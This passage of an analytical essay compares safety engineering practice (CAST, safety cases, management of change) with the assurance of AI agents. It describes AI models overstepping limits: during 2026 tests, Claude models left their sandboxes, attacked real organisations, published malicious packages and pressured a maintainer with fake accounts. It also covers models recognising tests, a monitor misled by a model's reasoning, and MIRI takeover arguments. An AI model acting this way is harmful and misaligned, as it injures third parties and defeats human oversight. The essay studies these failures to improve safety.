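Safety engineering already includes controls on people, which refutes the claim that it has no place for a component with goals. This doesn't show that engineers can control an AI agent, because those controls depend partly on people's limits. An employee who wants to defraud a company works at human speed, often needs help from colleagues and risks prison. An AI agent may be able to try thousands of approaches overnight. A hospital can ask a second person to sign, but a second copy of the same model is not an independent signer.

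Attackers are a closer comparison, but security engineers have not reliably beaten them. Byrnes observes that, after years of work, people can still trick every language model into ignoring its safeguards. Security engineers also put much of their effort into keeping attackers out, whereas an agent starts inside, with whatever access its job requires. The dishonest insider is a better precedent. Companies limit the damage an insider can do by giving each employee only the access they need, and a hospital can do the same with its agent.

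How well this works depends on whether the agent is better at finding routes than the analysts are at closing them. Present models seem persistent but not especially skilled at finding them. When Anthropic reran part of a 2026 incident with a monitor that blocked dangerous actions, its model Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks. But it made only fairly simple changes, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would broadly have stopped it. The experiment was small, and a more capable model might find a route that nobody had thought to block.

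### Why recognising a test weakens the evidence

A model may behave differently in a test than in use, even if conditions are otherwise the same, because being tested can itself change its behaviour. A pump, by contrast, works the same way on a test bench as in a plant under the same conditions.

Engineers have already had to deal with a product that recognised tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to detect official emissions tests and cut pollution fully only during them. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and investigators eventually found the code responsible. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and it contains no such code for investigators to find.

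A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous action. If it behaves the same way in tests as in use, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous actions is at most 3 in 10,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and is always careful in those, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, since its suspicions may not appear in its output.

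According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, so the figure alone doesn't show that the tests were worthless. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

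Even this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may be more careful than usual, so the test makes it look safer than it is. If it thinks nothing around it is real, it may instead be more reckless and look more dangerous than it is. Testers could try to measure the effect by running the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test. If the model's behaviour hardly changed, they would have more reason to trust their other results.

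### The 2026 incidents

A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them, and the company discovered the fourth later. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, had a live connection.

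- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between broke into outside systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise.
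- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then got into a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one outside system after failing to reach its target. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

AISI disclosed a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says nobody was harmed.

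### Reading the incidents with CAST

Leveson and her colleagues investigate accidents with CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method based on STAMP. She distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest is what happened, such as the runaway reaction at Moerdijk. The middle level is who or what caused it and how, which at Moerdijk included the operators' decision to add heat. The highest is why the controls allowed it. One reason was that Shell had not responded effectively to a change in the catalyst. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion.

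Leveson says most accident reports stop at the middle level and blame a software or human "failure". CAST analysts go on to ask what each controller believed, what feedback it had and why its action seemed reasonable. They concentrate on the highest level because the same weakness there can cause many different accidents. Applied to the public facts about Anthropic's four incidents, the three levels look roughly like this:

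| Level | Findings |
|---|---|
| What happened | During tests, Claude models reached the real internet and entered outside organisations' systems |
| Who or what, and how | The test environment had an open connection. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. The models discounted or misread evidence that they were attacking real organisations. Nobody was watching the logs closely enough to stop them |
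| Why the controls allowed it | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access and did not adequately check the connections before testing. Tests before release had never combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training |

The analysis extends beyond the model. Anthropic and its partner both had the wrong process model, because neither knew that the connection was open. They had the feedback to correct it in logs going back to January, but they did not review the logs thoroughly enough to notice. Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to abandon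 an impossible task, a flaw that STPA analysts could have found by asking what happens if the command to stop has no effect.

CAST also treats training as a matter for management. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises with impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls omitting the exercises a mistake. An investigator would recognise a familiar trade-off between safety and usability, which managers made using a test too insensitive to show how much safety they were giving up.

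Anthropic has not said publicly what the misunderstanding with its partner was or who was responsible for checking the connection, and an investigator would want to know both. Leveson had the same problem with the Moerdijk accident report, which gave no reason for several important design decisions.

### A faulty connection or a faulty model

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a model.) Safety engineers could accept this account almost entirely. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Khlaaf said that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the OpenAI incident. Her remark applies even better to these incidents, because OpenAI's models exploited a previously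 unknown flaw to get out, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

The Opus 4.7 incident supports this reading. Anthropic's researchers replayed key moments from it, both unmodified and with changes to the model's input. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of the unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, since the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence in the instructions saying which systems were off limits might have prevented the attack.

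Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain this way. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the date as 2026, which was correct. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

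Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the incidents as an error in the outermost layer of protection that exposed a second failure, in the model. It says the model was reckless and its reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

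This goes beyond the wrong process model that STAMP analysts usually look for. They usually remedy that with better feedback, which corrects a controller's picture of the world, but Mythos 5 had plenty of feedback and explained it away. People also do this, as the operators at Moerdijk did when they took the alarms as normal for startup, but those operators presumably had no wish to continue once they understood the danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Better information would not have been enough in those cases. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

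The biased reasoning also defeated one of Anthropic's safeguards. The company later ran a monitor based on another Claude model on records of the incident to test whether it would have caught it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

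Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote down that it had caused harm. It might be safer to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate when either raises an alarm. Anthropic also found that newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. It built them after the incidents, so this shows that monitors can guard against a known problem, but not that they would catch the next one.

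Anthropic made this assessment of its own models, and METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to conduct its own investigation of the four incidents. After its own incident, AISI strengthened its test environments, which it says must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It also investigated Mythos 5's alignment, because people increasingly use such models for long tasks without supervision.

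### Fixing the model and fixing its surroundings

Later results suggest that developers can make models less likely to leave their sandboxes. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its November model, Mythos 5.2, less likely to do so in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

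That is nearly a thirteenfold reduction. Its value depends on how often test environments have holes. Suppose 1 in 100 has a hole like the one in these tests, and the models behave the same way in all of them. Mythos 5 would then leave its sandbox in about 39 of every 10,000 tests, and Mythos 5.2 in about 3. Anthropic could have achieved the same reduction with Mythos 5 by cutting the share of faulty environments from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,260. Using Mythos 5.2 in those improved environments would lower the rate to about 1 in 40,000 tests.

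The two remedies look equally good in this calculation, but engineers can be much more confident about the surroundings. They can check whether a machine has an internet connection by trying to connect, and the machine won't behave differently because it is being tested. The evidence about Mythos 5.2 comes from tests that the model may have recognised. Help Net Security reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

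This could bias the 3.1% in either direction. The model may have stayed in its sandbox because it suspected a test of its obedience. But in September, when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as at least partly fake. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If suspicion makes a model more reckless, Mythos 5.2 might leave its sandbox even less often in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. The incidents justify this advice, because a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it can mistake a real situation for a simulation.

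The reason for the improvement is also in dispute. In October, before Mythos 5.2 came out, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for training. Its researchers continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of the alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Both started from the same point, so this is a better comparison than one between different generations. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, so they don't rule out the possibility that the copy did better because it knew it was being evaluated.

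Although its models had improved, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. This is reasonable, since the incidents had exposed a weakness in its testing methods as well as in one model.

When a test doesn't need the internet, securing the test environment is the better first step, because engineers already know how to close a connection and check that it is closed. This clearly supports the safety engineers' argument. But many people buy agents to work with their email, accounts and files, and these agents need the connection. A company can narrow an agent's access and require approval for its most dangerous actions. The outcome still depends on what the model does with its remaining access when it can't complete its task by permitted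 means and a forbidden route is open.

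## Safety cases, model updates and learning from accidents

Somebody has to decide whether a system may operate, even when the evidence about it is mixed. In several British industries, including nuclear power and defence, that decision rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. AI companies and researchers have adopted the term, but some safety engineers think they have adopted little of the practice behind it.

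### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. For the hospital's medicine agent they might look like this:

- **Scope:** this version of the agent, on adult wards, with a pharmacist checking every order.
- **Objectives:** dangerous doses reach patients no more often than they did before the hospital had the agent.
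- **Arguments:** an out-of-date kidney test is one route to a dangerous dose of gentamicin, and the ordering software blocks that route whatever the agent does. The case needs a similar argument for each of the other routes.
- **Evidence:** test results for the software, the pharmacists' records and the hazard analysis that identified the routes.

A safety case differs from a folder of test results or a list of good practices because it includes an argument for why the evidence is enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

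Engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Before the hospital buys its agent, the case consists mostly of claims without evidence, which shows the engineers what they need to test. Once the agent is in use, each order that a pharmacist rejects is new evidence for or against a claim. When the hospital retires the agent, the case has to show that no patient is left with an order that nobody is monitoring.

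British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the company to show how it meets it, since the company knows its own plant best. Buhl and colleagues think this suits advanced AI because nobody yet knows which specific rules would make it safe, and bad rules are hard to change. They admit that reviewing a safety case takes more judgement than checking compliance with a rule, so a poor one may be approved.

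Both sides appeal to the record of safety cases in other industries, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) concede in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues say that most practitioners consider them effective.

### Safety cases for frontier models

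Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. They make an "inability argument" that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and testers show that the model doesn't have them.

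They offer this only as an illustration. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to establish that figure directly. Inferring "1 in 10 million" from "the model failed these tests" therefore depends almost entirely on expert judgement about what a catastrophe would require.

The inability argument also stops applying as models improve. The developer of a dangerously capable model would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

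### The engineers' objections

Feakins, Habli and Morgan examine this work and its successors in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but that precedent does not support researchers who leave out what those industries do.

Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly wait until deployment to argue that a model is safe, and then argue it on the grounds that nobody has found the model doing anything bad. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A fuller case for an AI model would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data or whether to build a new type of model whose reasoning is harder to read.

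They also have more specific criticisms:

- One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence alone, and doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient.
- Researchers at AISI divide the work into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", although decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.
- The AISI researchers also imply that an organisation's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it matters more as systems become more capable.
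- An influential early paper by Clymer and others counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could kill enough people.

The complaint about timing applies more to some of this work than to the rest. Clymer and his co-authors say they focus on deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but also recommend that developers use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide what safeguards it needs. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation and want safety cases to be used this way much more.

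### Design decisions or observed behaviour

Two months before that critique appeared, Sung Une Lee and colleagues explained in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why AI researchers rely so heavily on tests. They argue that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A safety case for AI must therefore depend more on what the system does and less on what its developers designed it to do.

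There may be no right answer to test an AI system against. Developers often have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody ever certified. Lee and colleagues would keep safety cases for AI, but with new templates and evidence that developers update continually.

The aircraft comparison works because aerospace engineers can predict the effects of their decisions. They can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing. A developer who removes weapons research from the training data can expect the model to know less about weapons, but has to test the model to find out how much less. So for AI, a record of careful decisions can't replace tests of behaviour.

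Records of early decisions are still useful, particularly when a model may recognise that it is being tested. An auditor does not need to question the model to check whether the developer removed the documents. Anthropic would also have had to justify leaving alignment exercises out of Mythos 5 if its safety case had begun with training.

### An example argument with the numbers missing

Feakins and colleagues give an example of the kind of argument they want. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Under this claim, they list two hazardous events. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The second is the model giving people dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer claims to have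 sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

For weapons, the evidence includes filtered training data, further training to refuse requests, identity checks on users and monitoring of outputs. For deceptive alignment, it includes training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, examination of its internal states, and monitoring for unfaithful reasoning. The diagram also marks the list of hazardous events as needing its own argument that it is complete, which developers could easily forget to make.

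The template uses "X%" as a placeholder for every result, but the argument would have a gap even with real numbers. Much of the evidence is relative, such as an X% decrease in harmful outputs compared with earlier models, whereas the main claim is absolute. If an earlier model gave useful weapons advice in 1 conversation in 1,000, a 90% decrease would still leave 1 in 10,000, and the template doesn't indicate whether that is low enough.

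In the example safety case, one piece of evidence on deceptive alignment is that the model showed awareness of being evaluated in under X% of examples. A developer would have struggled to claim this for the version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested, which nearly always considered that it might be in a test. The example safety case starts earlier in development than the AI researchers' versions do, but much of its evidence comes from the same kinds of test.

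### The Nimrod and paper safety

Safety engineers have produced bad safety cases themselves. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan with everyone on board. Leveson reports that Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people assuring the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. Safety engineers now use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what everyone already wants to believe.

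Leveson thinks this is typical when assurance comes late. By then a major change would be very expensive, so everyone is under pressure not to find a reason for one. AI companies with a launch date are under the same pressure. This supports the complaint about timing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar doubts. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe, and that this is worse if the company would release the model anyway and wants the document to make it look good. He doesn't expect companies to produce serious safety cases for the risks that worry him most.

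He would have companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report would collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It needn't conclude how large the risk is. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it and check that the company hadn't removed anything important.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is repeating a debate engineers have had for years. The first point answers his objection to bad safety cases, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write them. Safety assurance for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, went wrong even in a country with decades of experience with safety cases. AI companies have much less experience and at least as much commercial pressure.

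The Nimrod inquiry proposed what sounds like Greenblatt's idea, replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and his co-authors for recommending risk cases and note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, but don't explain why the ministry's decision was right.

Greenblatt's proposal also has a drawback, which he discusses. If a developer can't produce a required safety case, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas if its risk report contains no compelling evidence of danger, it may seem free to go ahead, even if nobody looked hard for that evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a badly argued safety case would cause enough alarm to stop them. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report, where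 others can criticise it. That seems better than either document alone, since the company would still have to make its argument and readers would have the evidence against it.

Anthropic has since adopted the format. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, says Anthropic's first risk report is 104 pages long but conspicuously omits some risks. It recommends a section on "Risks Not Considered" that gives a reason for each omission, which is much what a safety engineer would ask of a list of hazards.

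### York's middle position

Habli and his colleagues at the University of York have tried to combine the two approaches. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four connected parts. The first covers ethics, including who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. The second covers the whole system in its setting, such as an ambulance service or a ship. The other two cover the AI model within the system, with separate patterns for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

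Like Khlaaf and Dobbe, Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context. But they accept that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and to assess its safety as soon as its setting is known. The AI researchers' tests would then be part of the safety case, but not all of it.

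The argument is most convincing for models with one purpose. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, or a disturbed heart rhythm. They found that the system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made one in 3%. They changed its training to penalize sudden dose changes and gave it information about the previous change in dose, after which the figure fell to 8%.

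This is what the engineers mean by starting early. A hazard to patients led to a requirement, which led to a change in training, and a measurement showed how much the change helped. The problem remained, since 8% is still well above the clinicians' rate.

The part of the argument about general-purpose models is much less developed. It mostly reorganises the earlier proposal by Clymer and his co-authors. In this version, a developer argues for each capability either that it can't lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence again comes from evaluations, audits and red-teaming. As an example, Habli and colleagues cite a government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which testers got past the safeguards and obtained help with potentially harmful requests. The BIG argument shows where the missing evidence should go but gives no method for obtaining it.

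### The catalyst at Moerdijk

A good safety case can become false when something changes. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, it was the catalyst. KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, published an article about the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). The article, *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, traces the belief that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene to a 1977 test, at 130°C, of the catalyst then in use. Shell later changed the plant several times and adopted an improved catalyst. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the new catalyst contained more active metals in oxidised form. In 2014 it reacted with ethylbenzene, and the explosions threw debris as far as 800 metres.

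Engineers try to prevent this through management of change. Before anyone alters a plant, a program or a procedure, someone has to work out which parts of the safety analysis the change affects and repeat those parts. At Moerdijk, a request to change the catalyst should have led Shell to revisit the 1977 test and run a new one. Leveson says that Shell either did not follow its procedures for managing change or did not use them effectively.

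Some changes happen without anyone requesting them, so engineers also watch for signs of increasing risk, known as leading indicators. Chemical companies commonly count leaks. Leveson argues that counting leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major accidents of recent decades, and proposes basing indicators on assumptions instead. During the hazard analysis, engineers write down what must remain true for the design to be safe and arrange for someone to check it. For Moerdijk, the assumption was that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, and the indicator would have been any change in the catalyst's composition.

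This method transfers easily to some AI hazards. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 were safe only if the test environment had no internet connection, and a program could have checked for one before each test.

### Models replaced every few months

The new catalyst was one change in a plant that had run for decades, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model every few months. Lee and colleagues point out that the companies using the model may get no notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification. An indicator that detects a change of model is easy to build, but it would go off constantly. It is harder to decide what to test again and to finish testing before the next model arrives.

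Suppose the hospital's medicine agent places 1,000 orders a day and its supplier replaces the model every four months. To show with 95% confidence that a new version places no more than 1 dangerous order in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 orders without a dangerous one, which takes 30 days. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it needs 300 days, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model twice.

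The hospital can go faster by running the new model on old patient records, where its orders can't hurt anyone. The model could produce 300,000 orders within days. Checking each for a minute would take pharmacists 5,000 hours. But if they checked only the orders on which the old and new models disagreed, and these were 2% of the total, they would need 100 hours. Checking only disagreements misses mistakes that both models make, so it works only if the hospital had good evidence about the old model. Old records also don't show how doctors and nurses would have reacted to the new model's orders.

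Resting the safety case on parts that don't change helps even more. The software that holds gentamicin until there is a new kidney test works the same way whichever model places the order, so its tests remain valid when the model changes. A claim that the agent itself notices failing kidneys needs new evidence after every model update. A hospital that expects frequent updates therefore has an extra reason to use the external guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It could also insist on a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

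Developers of general-purpose models have a harder job because no set of old records covers everything people will use a new model for. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model exceeds this margin, the developer must write a new safety case. This is a sensible form of management of change, but it depends on forecasting how much a model will improve.

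Lee and colleagues describe another proposal, the "dynamic" safety case, which connects claims to live measurements. If the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks falls from 99% to 95%, the software marks the claim as doubtful and somebody reviews it. Such a safety case could keep pace with frequent updates, but only for properties that somebody has chosen to measure. The chemists at Moerdijk would have known which reaction to test if anyone had asked them, whereas the developer of a new model may not know which abilities it has that the last one lacked.

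### Accidents that nobody can learn from

Safety cases spread through British industry largely because of disasters. Habli and colleagues list the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 for offshore oil and gas, and the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988 for railways. The construction industry adopted safety cases after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. After each disaster, people could hold an inquiry and change the rules. Some AI researchers object that safety engineering developed its methods by learning from accidents, and that an accident with a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

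In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI distinguish the time before an AI can overpower humanity from the time after. They argue that people can learn from failures before that point, but that what they learn has to work on the first try afterward, with an AI more capable than any they have tested.

Engineers can reply that hazard analysis is meant to let them act before an accident. Leveson wants engineers to identify safety requirements at the start of a project, before there is a detailed design to test. Her best example shows that safety engineers can do more than react to disasters. At the fertiliser plant, the STPA team found the causes of a hydrogen fire using only information from before the plant opened.

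But the team's success depended on knowledge that others had gained over decades of running chemical plants. Researchers also know the analysis was right because the fire had happened. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI that could overpower humanity, and nobody could safely check an analysis of one against a real accident.

Engineers can sometimes learn from earlier incidents before a disaster happens. Shell could have learned the lesson of the Moerdijk explosion beforehand if it had responded properly to earlier incidents at its other plants. The AI incidents of 2026 gave developers a similar opportunity, and Anthropic changed its monitoring afterwards.

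How much we can learn from near misses with weaker models depends on whether stronger ones fail in the same ways. The same reaction occurred at Moerdijk and at the other plants, so the earlier incidents were a good guide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect important differences between an AI that can't escape human control and one that can. If they are right, near misses with today's models will reveal some of the problems but perhaps not the fatal one. Nobody can test whether they are right without risking that fatal failure.

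A strict reviewer of safety cases wouldn't have to settle the dispute, because the developer has to show that the system is acceptably safe. If it can't, the reviewer refuses permission. The engineers' own rule therefore leads to the conclusion MIRI wants, at least for systems whose first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it.

### What the law requires

Recent laws require much less than that rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose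 models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

None of these laws appears to prescribe a hazard analysis method, so a developer can use STPA, expert workshops or its own procedure. Buhl and colleagues would see an advantage in this, because a method written into law might soon be out of date. But they also distinguish a framework, which sets out how a company will manage risk across all its models, from a safety case, which has to show that a particular model is safe enough. A safety case therefore has to justify the framework as well as show that the company followed it.

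Dutch regulators gave Shell similar freedom at Moerdijk and left the company to identify its own shortcomings. Leveson says the regulators either didn't notice or didn't react when Shell departed from its own safety management system. An auditor who checks an AI company's conduct against its framework should catch that kind of departure, but could still approve a company that follows a bad framework.
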